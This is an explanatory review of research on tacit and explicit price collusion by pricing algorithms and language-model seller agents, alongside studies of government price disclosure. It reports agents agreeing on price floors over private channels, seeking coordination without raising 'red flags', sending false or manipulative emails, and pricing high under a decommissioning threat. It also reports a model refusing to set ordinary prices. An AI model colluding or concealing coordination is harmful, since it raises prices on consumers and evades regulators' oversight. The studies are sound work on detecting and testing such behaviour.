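Byrne, de Roos and colleagues found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that price competition weakened after Coles left. The authority wanted the opposite, but the result resembles Brown and MacKay's finding that a difference in speed can soften competition. A retailer that reacts slowly poses less threat of undercutting its rivals every hour. It can also lead a price increase more convincingly, because its rivals know it will hold its price for a while.

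The case provides little evidence about what would have happened if every retailer had lost access, but it shows a danger in settlements that bind only one defendant. The remaining retailers kept the tool that helped them respond to each other, and could now also predict how Coles would behave.

### When authorities published prices themselves

Several governments have made prices more visible in the hope of helping buyers, with very different results.

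In 1993, the Danish competition authority began to publish the prices that each supplier of ready-mixed concrete actually charged for two grades in three regions. Suppliers had previously given customers individual discounts that their rivals could not see. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. They concluded that neither a construction boom nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase.

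Once the authority published prices, suppliers no longer had to detect each other's secret discounts themselves, which was the problem Stigler had described. Buyers also learned what other customers paid, but they could make little use of this because few suppliers were close enough to deliver concrete before it set.

Chile introduced a website with petrol prices in 2012 and extended it across the country in stages. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) compared areas that had the website with areas still waiting for it. Margins rose by roughly a tenth on average, but by less where drivers searched for prices more actively. Stations already displayed their prices on signs, so even making public information easier to collect can help sellers more than buyers.

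From 2015, Israeli law required large supermarket chains to post the prices of all their products online for each store. Ater and Rigbi (2023), in *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising*, found that prices then fell by 4% to 5% and that chains charged more similar prices across their own stores. Newspapers and discount chains used the data to compare the cost of shopping at different supermarkets, so shoppers could benefit without checking prices themselves.

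### Why the results differ

Disclosure helps whichever side previously had more trouble getting the information. Danish concrete suppliers learned about discounts that had been secret. Israeli supermarkets could already send someone to check a competitor's shelf prices, while a family had no practical way to compare dozens of products across several stores. Petrol is an intermediate case because anyone can read the signs, but a retailer has a stronger reason than a driver to study every one in the city.

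The same reasoning helps explain why the closures achieved so little. The airline decree removed particular kinds of messages but left fares visible, so airlines could still propose an increase, see who followed and punish those who did not. Preset bids in the spectrum auctions also removed a code but left the bids visible. Anonymous bidding went further because it hid information that bidders needed to threaten a particular rival. Removing pricing agents' private messages while leaving their rivals' prices on a public board is closer to the airline decree and preset bids than to anonymous bidding.

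None of these closures has been shown to lower prices permanently. Airline fares fell only temporarily, studies of spectrum auctions after the rule changes counted signals instead of revenue, and the petrol settlement seems to have backfired. The strongest evidence that hiding information can keep prices down comes from Denmark, where prices rose sharply after the authority made such information public. But the discounts there had been private between supplier and customer, so the case is a poor guide to markets with posted prices.

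Regulators can avoid most of this conflict by banning signals that are useful only to sellers. Passengers had no reason to miss ticket dates that were wrong more than half the time, and nobody needed a market number at the end of a bid. Such bans do buyers almost no harm, so even a small or temporary benefit may justify them. But sellers can switch to signals that customers do use, as the airlines did when they began testing increases with real fares over a weekend.

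## Experiments with language-model sellers, with and without a way to talk

The airlines had spent years learning to read each other's fares by the time the US government restricted their fare database. Language-model agents, by contrast, can start a market with no shared history, and an experimenter can run the same market with and without messages. This makes it easier to measure what sellers gain from talking and how well they can coordinate through prices alone.

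### Pricing software before language models

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that two Q-learning programs could learn to collude in the test market without exchanging messages. Each program keeps a table of estimates, written Q(s, p), of the profit it can eventually expect if it charges price p after a round in which the sellers charged the pair of prices s. After every round it corrects one entry:

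new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q in the next situation)

Here δ is the discount factor, and α determines how far a single result moves the estimate. Keppo and colleagues, who later set such a program against a language model, used an α of 0.15, so the latest result made up 15% of the new estimate. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it tries a random price instead, but less and less often.

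Calvano's programs ended up with high prices. They punished a price cut by lowering their own prices, then eased the punishment over several rounds. In a 2021 follow-up, *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, the programs could not observe their rivals' actions exactly. According to Fish and colleagues, they still learned to punish in this way if they had enough time, so the less exact information did not prevent collusion.

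But few firms would want this software, because it needs so much training and competitors can easily exploit it once they know how it behaves. Language models come already trained, so Fish and colleagues tested whether they would also charge high prices.

### Two agents with only prices to go on

They used GPT-4 because it did best in a preliminary test, in which each of five models set prices as the only seller in its market. Only GPT-4 settled on the monopoly price. Claude 2.1 ended two of its three runs by refusing to set prices, on the grounds that its advice might "take advantage of consumers".

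In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents competed in the test market without messages. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, which we call the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt. The profit prompt told the agent to explore different strategies but to avoid anything that would "undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt invited "risky or aggressive options" and reminded the agent that it would usually sell more if it charged less than its competitor. They ran each prompt 21 times, for 300 rounds each time.

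Prices in the last 50 rounds were above the competitive level under both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, they averaged 1.689, or 0.48 on the price index. With the profit prompt, they were clearly higher, and in some runs they exceeded the monopoly price. The sellers' combined profit under that prompt was close to the monopoly profit.

The undercutting prompt gave its agents no information that the others lacked. When the researchers asked new agents whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more, agents with either prompt said yes in 20 out of 20 trials. The difference in emphasis apparently changed their prices. A regulator who read the two prompts would find no instruction to collude in either, and might not guess which one led to higher prices.

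Prices also stayed high when demand varied at random and when one product was better than the other. When one agent had the undercutting prompt and the other had the profit prompt, the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. A seller might therefore prefer that prompt, although two sellers who both use it earn less than two who both use the profit prompt.

In a further test, Fish and colleagues added a preference for early profit to the undercutting prompt. The average price over 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as before, although less patient sellers should find collusion harder to sustain. The agents were also 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars in their plans. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future made the model consider it more, even though the prompt played down its importance.

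A more explicit instruction did work in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, where each agent's prompt stated its discount factor. The agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model. Two agents with a discount factor of 0.95 charged 1.80 on average, while two with a discount factor of 0 charged 1.47, the competitive price. The models differ as well as the prompts, but a vague preference for early profit may be too weak to make an agent ignore future prices.

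### Planting a thought in an agent's notes

The agents' written plans suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues split all the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. A software measure of meaning placed 221 of these closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60% of those came from agents with the profit prompt. But an agent might write about price wars without that affecting the price it sets.

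To test whether an agent's notes affect its prices, the researchers returned to early rounds of finished runs and replaced the notes with a single sentence, such as one advising against steep cuts that might set off a price war. The agent then chose that round's price again. Over 3,024 such trials, its price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. When the sentence recommended undercutting instead, the price was 0.038 lower on average over 4,032 trials. Erasing the old notes cannot explain both results, because the researchers erased them in both cases and prices moved in opposite directions.

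The notes therefore influenced prices, at least in the next round. The effect was modest, at 0.039, or about 9% of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices. It was smaller for agents with the profit prompt (0.020) than for those with the undercutting prompt (0.058). Perhaps the agents with the profit prompt already tended to avoid price wars, even when they did not write about them.

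Evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker. With the profit prompt, when a rival's price was 10 cents lower in one round, an agent's own price was about 1 cent lower in the next, on average. With the undercutting prompt, the difference was only 0.2 cents. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with rewards and punishments, but a seller maximizing its profit in each round separately would also cut its price when its rival did. In the test market, if the rival charges 1.825 instead of 1.925, the most profitable price for a single round falls by nearly 4 cents. A deviation test, which forces one seller to cut its price, can better distinguish the two explanations.

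In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, a model released two months earlier. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, or 0.70 and 0.55 on the price index. Two sellers who always charged 1.79 would each earn about 32.5 per round, but these agents averaged 27.2, so their prices probably varied a good deal. Despite the model's greater reasoning ability, the average price was still above the competitive level, though below the fully collusive one.

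### A private channel, then only a public board

Unlike the GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 agents, some agents in Anthropic's pricing game, published in August 2026, could talk to each other over a private channel. Each version of the game had three to eight agents, which all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise their own profit. The agents with a private channel began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one told the others that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

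With every direct channel removed, the agents still matched prices to the penny on the public listings board, and Anthropic counts this as collusion.

The post does not state how many runs there were, what prices the agents charged or what the competitive price would have been. This makes the result hard to interpret, because identical sellers also match prices when they compete fully. The wholesale price in Anthropic's game was 10. If the cheapest seller got every buyer, prices that matched to the penny could have come from agents competing as hard as they could, at 10.01, or from agents competing less hard, at 15.

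Language-model agents can converge without colluding. Keppo and colleagues treated prices as settled once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. Their agents with a discount factor of 0 settled at the competitive price after an average of 159 rounds, sooner than the patient agents.

Copies of one model may also choose the same number because they reason alike. Anthropic presents the pricing game as an example of this conformity. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents building a computer game gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Sellers that similar could read the same board and arrive at the same price without any of them expecting a price cut to be punished. Similarity can also hurt them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, where each player can cooperate or betray the other, the agents settled on one strategy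 and all betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

Price matching can still be part of a collusive strategy. Suppose two sellers in the test market charge the monopoly price and each copies the other's last price. A seller that cuts its price to 1.66 earns 7.5 more in that round, but once its rival matches the cut, it earns about 4.5 less per round than before. After two rounds of matched prices, it has lost more than it gained. Whether the threat of a matching cut kept prices up in Anthropic's game depends on the price at which the agents matched, which the post doesn't report.

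Sellers can also collude while charging different prices. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, an automated process revised the agents' prompts three times. The later prompts increasingly included rules for keeping a steady discount to competitors' prices and for avoiding ties. An authority that looked only for identical prices would miss sellers who followed these rules and wrongly suspect many who were competing.

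### Sellers who had to bargain with buyers

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) found much less coordination among silent sellers in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. Five agents sold metal to five others over 30 rounds. In each round of a double auction, sellers post asking prices and buyers post bids. The auction then matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each matched pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Each lot was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer. In one condition, sellers could message all the other sellers each round. The sellers ran on GPT-4.1, and each condition had ten sessions.

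Agrawal and colleagues use 90 as the competitive price. Sellers who could talk kept their asks above it, and their asks became more similar over time. Sellers who could not talk did not keep theirs above 90 after the first ten rounds. The high asks at the start are weak evidence of coordination, because the experimenters began every session with asks between 95 and 100.

| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit (95% interval) |
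|---|---|---|
| Messages between sellers | 90.5 (88.1 to 92.9) | 451 (381 to 521) |
| No messages | 87.7 (86.2 to 89.7) | 613 (385 to 919) |

The intervals overlap for both measures, so messages had a clearer effect on what sellers asked for than on what they received. The sellers who talked earned less on average, probably because they sold less. Dividing total profit by the average margin gives roughly 43 lots for the sellers who talked and 79 for those who did not, out of a possible 150. The sellers who talked seem to have lost many trades by holding out together for high prices.

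The figure of 90 is also less well defined than the competitive price in the test market. With five sellers who would accept anything above 80 and five buyers who would pay anything below 100, any price in between would clear the market, and Agrawal and colleagues chose the midpoint. An average of 87.7 may therefore show that the buyers bargained well, even if the sellers coordinated to some extent.

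The sellers' instructions affected the price more than the messages did. In another condition with messages, a note from the chief executive warned sellers that management was tracking the average price of their trades and would decommission them if margins were too low. The average trade price rose to 96.3. The note did not mention cooperating with competitors, but it emphasized a high price per trade over total profit, so an agent could comply on its own by refusing low-priced trades.

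### Conversations that did not raise prices

In Neves and Bussmann's *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, prices were mostly lower when agents could talk. Two agents competed in a market where the competitive price was 6 and the monopoly price was 8. The experiments used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, with prompts in English and Portuguese. The prompts in the table encouraged agents to explore prices actively. When conversation was allowed, the agents could also discuss anything that might help them earn more.

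| Model and language | Median prices of the two sellers, no conversation | With conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 7.30 and 7.30 | 6.79 and 6.82 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | 8.30 and 8.30 | 4.95 and 5.44 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | 7.01 and 8.90 | 7.02 and 7.21 |

The agents discussed coordination. In round 17 of the English run, one asked whether the other had considered "price collusion to maximize our combined profits". They agreed to raise prices by 5 to 10 cents at a time and to explain any larger change afterwards. Later they repeatedly told each other that they could not collude explicitly. One said that sharing price information might look like collusion and asked for another way to achieve a similar level of coordination without raising "any red flags".

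The sellers who wrote these messages charged less than the sellers who could not talk, even though an investigator would find the messages incriminating. The agents took about 150 rounds to reach high prices, a delay that Neves and Bussmann attribute to caution. Talking about collusion may have led the models to factor in its illegality, whereas a silent agent looking for profitable prices has no reason to bring up the law. But each figure comes from one run that the researchers chose as representative, so chance could account for much of the difference. Changing the language of the prompt moved prices by similar amounts.

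Private messages may still matter when agents can see every price. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 simulated years of Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents, usually four, run competing vending machines at one location. Agents could see their rivals' prices and stock and send emails that only the recipient could read. Their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited collusion. The 13 language models sent 2,583 emails.

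A language model sorted the emails, and software checked factual claims against the simulation's records. Together they labelled 12.6% of the emails misaligned, a category that covers false claims, manipulation, threats and collusion. False claims made up about 65% of the misaligned emails. Messages related to collusion made up about 21%, or roughly 70 emails, which is less than 3% of all emails. In one of these, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to charge $3.00 for water and offered to share supplier contacts in return.

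That email proposed a price. In theory, when prices are visible, private messages are useful mainly for such proposals. A few models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, focused on price proposals much more than other models did.

The study measured what agents wrote, so it does not establish that the proposals raised prices. Its rules never flag an agent for raising, cutting or matching a price on its own initiative, since that is ordinary competition, and its "tacit collusion" category covers only hints in emails. If every agent had stopped writing and followed the highest displayed price, the measured rate of collusion would have dropped to zero.

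### Hiding prices and adding sellers

Keppo and colleagues varied what agents could see rather than what messages they could send. In their standard market, two patient agents saw each other's price history and charged 22% more than the competitive price. In ten further runs, one agent saw only its own prices, sales and profits, while the other still saw everything. Prices in those runs were 7% above the competitive level, and the price index fell from 0.73 to 0.23.

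In one run described in the paper, the agent without data settled on a price of 1.60. The agent with full information tried a higher price, got no response, and eventually settled on 1.55. In the test market, the most profitable single-round price against 1.60 is about 1.53, so the agent with full information was close to ordinary competitive behavior. The remaining 7% may have come mostly from the other agent misjudging its best price. If so, withholding data from one agent reduced collusion even more than the average price suggests.

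The result was less encouraging with GPT-5-mini, a newer commercial model. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, 57% above the competitive price, and hiding the rival's prices from one of them lowered the average only to 2.09, or 42% above. The monopoly price is 1.925, far below 2.31. Two sellers who both charge 2.31 earn about 24 each per round, barely more than under competition, while at 2.09 they earn almost 32 each. Hiding the prices from one agent therefore helped buyers a little and probably helped the sellers much more, because it brought their prices closer to the monopoly level.

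Closing a marketplace's public board would hide prices from both agents, which Keppo and colleagues did not do. Their experiment is closer to the Australian petrol settlement, which cut off only one retailer, although competition weakened in the Australian case.

Adding sellers also made it harder to keep prices high. The paper reports prices 36% above the competitive level for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five, but all of these percentages use the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, so the comparison makes the agents in larger markets look more competitive than they were. The benchmarks below are calculated separately for each number of sellers, using the formula for the test market.

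| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price index | Average rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.73 | 195 |
| Three | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 208 |
| Four | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 | 542 |
| Five | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 | Did not settle within 1,000 |

Three agents charged almost exactly the monopoly price. Five agents charged about 15% more than the competitive price for five sellers. That figure may be too low, because for markets that never settled the paper averages only the lowest price in the final round. Groups of three or four people who could see prices but not talk scored between 0.03 and 0.06 on the same index. The gap supports the idea that copies of one model coordinate more easily than people do, but does not prove it, because the agents had up to 1,000 rounds and the people had a few dozen.

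Differences between the agents also reduced prices. A patient agent paired with one with a discount factor of 0 averaged 1.62. When a Q-learning program played against a language model, the two never settled on a common price, and the language model stopped trying to keep prices steady.

### Telling agents not to collude

A seller can change an agent's instructions much more easily than a regulator can redesign a market. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. The average price of two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04, just above their cost of 1. At that price each seller earns about 2.2 per round, a tenth of the competitive profit.

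This is a very large effect for one instruction, but it pushed prices so far below the competitive level that no firm would want to use it. The effect may also have more to do with GPT-5-mini than with collusion. Agents with a discount factor of 0 charged 1.05 without the instruction, when they should have charged 1.47, so the model seems to price much too low whenever it has no reason to think ahead. Under the instruction, only agents with unequal information ended up near the competitive price, at 1.44. Each of these conditions had only five runs.

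An outsider would also find it hard to check whether a firm had given the instruction, and could not rely on the agent's own assurance. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not.

### Announcements to all sellers

Human sellers raised their prices somewhat when they could announce a price in advance. An equivalent test with language models would let each agent publish a planned price that buyers and rivals could read, then compare the results with a market that showed only current prices.

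*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has the closest design among these experiments. In an optional phase before each round of its simulated marketplace, sellers post messages, such as plans for what they will list, to a stream that all sellers can read. Buyers have a separate stream. Sellers then decide what quality to produce and what quality to advertise.

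Lei and colleagues included the communication phase in their markets, but used it mainly to give sellers news of higher fees, a price war or financial distress. They report no comparison that isolates the effect of the sellers' own announcements. Even that comparison would not show whether announcements affect prices, because the platform in their simulation sets every price. The announcements could help sellers coordinate false claims about quality. Since buyers cannot read them, they are closer to a private channel than to an airline's published fare plans.

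### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Market | Information and messages | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 | Two sellers in the test market | Rivals' past prices | Index 0.48 with the undercutting prompt, higher with the profit prompt |
| Fish and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Same | Rivals' past prices | Index 0.70 with the profit prompt |
| Keppo and colleagues, DeepSeek | Two to five sellers in the test market | Rivals' past prices | Index from 1.00 (three sellers) to 0.26 (five) |
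| Same | Two sellers | Only one seller saw its rival's prices | Index 0.23 |
| Anthropic | Three to eight sellers with equal costs | Private channel | Price floors agreed by round 3; prices not stated |
| Same | Same | Public listings board, no direct messages | Prices matched to the penny; level not stated |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Five sellers and five buyers in a double auction | Bids and asks, with or without messages between sellers | Average trade price 90.5 with messages, 87.7 without |
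| Neves and Bussmann, Gemini in English | Two sellers | Past prices, with or without conversation | Index 0.40 with conversation, 0.65 without |
| Li and colleagues | Usually four vending businesses | Visible prices and private emails | Under 3% of emails related to collusion; effect on prices not measured |
| Lei and colleagues | Sellers of goods with hidden quality; platform sets prices | Messages to all sellers | No separate result for announcements |

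The number of sellers explains part of the disagreement. In both the test market and the double auction, silent agents kept prices high with two or three sellers but were much less successful with five. Anthropic's result would be the exception if its larger groups also charged high prices, but the post does not report results for groups of three and groups of eight separately.

The buyers' behavior also matters. In the test market, a formula decides how many units each seller sells, and a buyer cannot hold out for a better offer. In Agrawal and colleagues' auction, the buyers were agents that could refuse a price in one round and bid low again in the next, so sellers had to coordinate against buyers who were also trying to move the price. Most online shoppers either take the posted price or leave, so the test market is the better guide to retail, while the auction is more relevant to trade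 between businesses.

The studies also used different measures. A price index can be high because agents misjudged demand, as GPT-5-mini apparently did. Agents can fill their messages with plans that never affect a price, and identical prices can be fully competitive. Anthropic's agents could therefore have charged identical prices that were no higher than those Agrawal and colleagues' silent sellers would have charged in the same market.

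Only three of these experiments compared sellers with and without messages in otherwise similar markets. Anthropic published no prices, Neves and Bussmann relied on single runs, and Agrawal and colleagues found a difference in trade prices that could be due to chance. The evidence that language-model agents can keep prices high without messages is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how much further messages let them raise prices.

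These comparisons also provide little evidence about the effect of closing a channel that agents have already used. Four people who had been able to chat kept much of their price increase after the experimenters switched the chat off. Agents might keep even more, because an agent that agreed on a price floor in round 3 can copy it into its notes every round and still have it after the messages stop. Anthropic's post does not make clear whether its silent agents had talked to each other before. To test the effect of the notes, an experimenter would have to close the channel in the middle of a run, once with the notes intact and once with them erased.

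## Tests of whether the agents punish price cuts

Language-model agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages, but this is collusion only if they avoid price cuts because rivals would punish them. An agent that ignores its rival may also set a high price because it adds a fixed markup to its cost, picks a number that looks natural in the local currency, or misjudges how many buyers a lower price would attract.

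Closing a channel can only change the behavior of agents that use the information in it. For example, if two agents kept their prices high because each could see and match the other's cuts, a marketplace that hides rivals' prices lets either one undercut without an immediate response. But hiding prices has no effect on agents that simply charge twice their cost. The sellers would have to change those agents' instructions, model or training to change how they price.

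### Cutting one price in a copy of the market

Tran and Yu designed a deviation test that can distinguish these cases. Their program pauses a running market and copies it, including both agents' histories and notes and the random numbers that will affect the models' later answers. In the copy, it changes one agent's price for a single round, typically lowering it by 10%. Both versions then continue for several rounds.

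Suppose both agents charge 1.81 in the original market, and the program cuts one price to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival charges 1.63 in the copy's next round but still charges 1.81 in the original, it has fully matched the cut, and its response is 1. If it charges 1.81 in both, its response is 0. When Tran and Yu ran the two versions without any cut, models running on their own machines gave identical answers 94% to 98% of the time, compared with only 23% to 45% for a model they reached through OpenAI's service. Results for OpenAI's commercial models are therefore noisier.

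Even a seller that cares only about the current round's profit would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 of a rival's cut. Tran and Yu therefore test whether the agents respond by more than that and whether the cut is unprofitable. A seller that simply copies its rival's last price can meet both conditions.

One of the three kinds of added checks uses placebo agents. Their prompt is the same except that it tells them to maximise only the current round's profit, so they have no reason to punish a rival. The placebo results further weakened Fish and colleagues' evidence that GPT-4 punished its rival, because a placebo version of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, followed its rival's previous price about twice as strongly as GPT-4 had.

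Another check multiplies every cost and price by ten, as if the market had switched currencies. A seller with a real strategy should end up at the same point on the price index, but an agent that always adds 0.50 to its cost will not. At a cost of 1, it charges 1.50, close to the competitive price of 1.47. At a cost of 10, it charges 10.50, well below the competitive price of 14.73. The check cannot detect every fixed rule, because an agent that charges twice its cost keeps the same index in both currencies.

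Tran and Yu checked that the test detects agents known to punish. They told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with a round at the competitive price. It lowered its price by 1.72 times the cut. Q-learning programs lowered theirs by 1.3 times the cut, which supports Calvano and colleagues' claim that such programs learn to punish. But the Q-learning programs also cut prices after a rival raised its own, so they seem to punish any departure from the usual pattern.

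### One agent in nine

Tran and Yu tested nine language models that set prices from a prompt without further training. Six were open models whose average price index ranged from 0.26 to 2.02, so an investigator looking only at prices might have suspected several of them of collusion. Changing the currency moved the index in six of seven tests (one model was tested both with and without reasoning), because those agents had anchored on particular numbers. Mistral-7B fell from 0.75 to 0.09, for example, and Phi-4 from 0.85 to −0.09. Only Qwen3-32B followed a rival's cut more closely than a seller maximising its current profit would have, and its placebo version did the same. Two gpt-oss models charged close to the competitive price and did not punish price cuts.

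GPT-5.2 was the exception. When the program cut one agent's price by 10%, the other matched the cut almost exactly, with a response of 1.01. A seller maximising its current profit would have had a response of 0.37. Nine of the agents' 16 final plans also included a rule to match a lower rival price, at least within some range. One such rule was to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)".

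Yet only two of the eight GPT-5.2 sessions settled at cartel-like prices, with indexes of 0.75 and 0.88, and sellers in those sessions earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. In another session, the agents settled at about 2.56, far above the monopoly price, and earned less than they would have under competition. One of them had a rule for matching any cut below 2.55, so it was defending a price that hurt both sellers. The remaining sessions ended with low, unequal or still falling prices. Average profit across all eight sessions was 1.14 times the competitive profit, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 could evidently punish a price cut, but it often failed to find a price worth defending. A message that proposes a price might be most useful to agents like these.

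To test whether the matching was just a habit, Tran and Yu returned to one of the two successful sessions. They kept its history and the agents' plans, which called for matching cuts, but told the agents that only the current round's profit counted. The agents stopped following the plans, and their response fell from a full match to 0.40, about what a seller with that goal should do.

This is good evidence that the matching was strategic, though it comes from four cuts in a session chosen for its high prices. The agent that cut its price lost about as much against the placebo as against the rival that punished, so Tran and Yu identify punishment by the size of the response, not by that agent's losses.

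Their results also suggest caution in treating what agents write as evidence of what they will do. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and it did retaliate. Some open models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but never retaliated. By planting notes, Fish and colleagues showed that an agent's notes can influence its next price, but not that the agent will carry out a written threat.

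### What agents learn from the rivals they train against

A firm might train its own pricing agent instead of relying on a prompt. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to give profitable answers more often. They trained agents against different rivals, then paired each agent with a copy of itself.

| Rival during training | What the agent usually does against its copy | Price index | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
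|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Charges its cost plus 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 | No, because prices are already near the competitive level |
| A program that copies the agent's last price ("tit-for-tat") | Charges twice its cost | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes, in all three training runs |
| A program that keeps undercutting the monopoly price (the "cheater") | Charges twice its cost and copies its rival's price | 1.16 in the first run | 1.00 | No, in four of nine training runs |

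Agents trained against tit-for-tat and agents trained against the cheater charge almost the same prices and earn almost the same profits, so an observer could not use price records to tell them apart. Tit-for-tat never cuts its price first, so an agent trained against it learned to avoid provoking a cut but never learned to respond to one. When this agent plays against its copy, both keep their prices at 2.00, even though neither would respond if the other cut its price. Either could raise its profit from 33.3 to 42.1 by charging 1.80 for one round.

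The agent trained against the cheater matches such a cut in the next round. If the first seller has gone back to 2.00, its profit for that round is only 23.7, so it loses slightly more than it gained. This threat is weak, since cuts of up to 5% generally raised profit even when the copy matched them, while cuts of 20% lost money. In three of the nine training runs, prices stayed high but a 10% cut raised profit, and in two others the copies often pushed each other's prices down to cost or below.

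Nobody trained this agent to support a cartel. It matched the cheater's price because doing so won back sales. A price war would have deterred the cheater and earned more in the long run, but the agent tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities per run, too rarely to learn its value. Tran and Yu then forced a price war in a tenth of those cases and rewarded the agent as if it had chosen the war. In all four runs the agents learned to respond with a price war, but in three they mostly did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced one. An auditor therefore needs to test an agent at the prices it actually charges, since its behavior in training may be a poor guide.

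Hiding rivals' prices would stop the agent trained against the cheater from copying price cuts. The agent trained against tit-for-tat already ignores its copy's prices, so it would probably keep charging twice its cost. Tran and Yu did not run this comparison, but it shows how one agent's high price could depend on rivals' prices being public while another's does not.

### Messages without punishment

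Tran and Yu also tested whether messages help agents enforce collusion, but in a trading market instead of a pricing market. Two agents learn what an asset is worth before other traders do, and each decides how much to buy or sell. Large orders move the price against both agents, so colluding agents would trade less than competing ones. If one traded too much, the other would punish it by trading more.

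In each round, an agent could send the other a non-binding message of up to 30 words. Excluding messages that gave the asset's value as zero, when there was little reason to trade, 79% to 84% of Qwen3-8B's messages proposed acting together. One read, "I see V is high. Let's coordinate on buying." But more than half of these messages proposed trading more, and only 10% to 24% proposed trading less, as a cartel would require. None contained a threat. When Tran and Yu forced one agent to deviate, the other did not measurably respond.

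Messages made trading worse for the sellers. On an index where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, agents that saw each other's orders scored −1.42 without messages and −6.54 with them. They traded far too aggressively and lost money. Qwen3-8B did not collude in this market without messages either, so there was no collusion for messages to strengthen. A more informative test would give GPT-5.2, which already punishes price cuts, a message channel in the pricing market and measure whether it settles on profitable prices more often.

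### The same models with different information

A seller also decides what market data an agent sees and how often it sets a price. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that these choices can matter as much as the model. They compared two main designs in a market where the seller with the lowest price gets every buyer. The first, which we call the full-history agent, follows Fish and colleagues' design. It sees every past round, including the rival's prices, and sets one price per round. The second, the summary agent, sees summaries of past results. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it assigns probabilities to a list of possible prices, and a program uses those probabilities to draw prices. The summary agent costs much less to run because the seller calls the model far less often.

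Two full-history agents kept prices high, while two summary agents quickly fell to nearly the lowest prices on the list. To find out why, Bichler and colleagues changed the full-history agent's features one at a time in the test market. Prices stayed high when the agent chose probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices the most. Each variant had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

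The agents' notes also changed. With full histories and visible rival prices, 96% to 99% of the notes discussed the rival's behavior. With summaries and hidden prices, only 3% to 6% did, and the agents wrote mostly about which of their own prices had worked. This fits the idea that hiding prices removes an agent's reason to worry about retaliation. But the comparison did not measure how agents responded to a forced price cut, so it does not show whether the full-history agents punished each other.

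When prices were hidden from only one seller, both sellers' prices could still stay above cost. The full-history agent could hold a high price while the agent that could not see it learned from its own sales how far to undercut that price. The full-history agent sometimes cut its price briefly to win buyers back, then returned to the high price.

High prices can also result from one seller's simple pricing rule. In a single run, a full-history agent faced a program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it after a round without a sale. Sellers with equal prices split the buyers, so a tie counted as a sale. The agent matched the program's price from round 3, so the program kept raising its price, and both reached the highest allowed price by round 21.

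### Meeting the same rival again and again

Hiding prices may fail even when it makes punishment impossible. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) varied whether four agents stayed in two permanent pairs of competitors or changed competitors at random, about every 50 rounds. Each agent included a small language model, but a Q-learning table set its price. They also varied whether an agent could see its rival's prices and whether it could send messages.

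Keeping the same partner raised profits by 27% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels, and the effect was positive in all 20 paired comparisons. The effect also appeared when rivals' prices were hidden, with permanent partners settling at an average price of 1.66, compared with 1.58 for agents that changed partners. These agents could not respond to a price cut because the tables that set their prices contained no information about their rivals. In 80% of the tests on permanent pairs, a modest price cut would have immediately raised the profit of the agent that made it and drawn no response from its rival.

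Arslan and colleagues suggest that the two tables may rise together. When both sellers happen to try high prices, both earn well and raise their estimates of what a high price is worth. Agents that change partners share fewer of these experiences. About half of the predictions the researchers drew from this theory held, so it is plausible but unproven.

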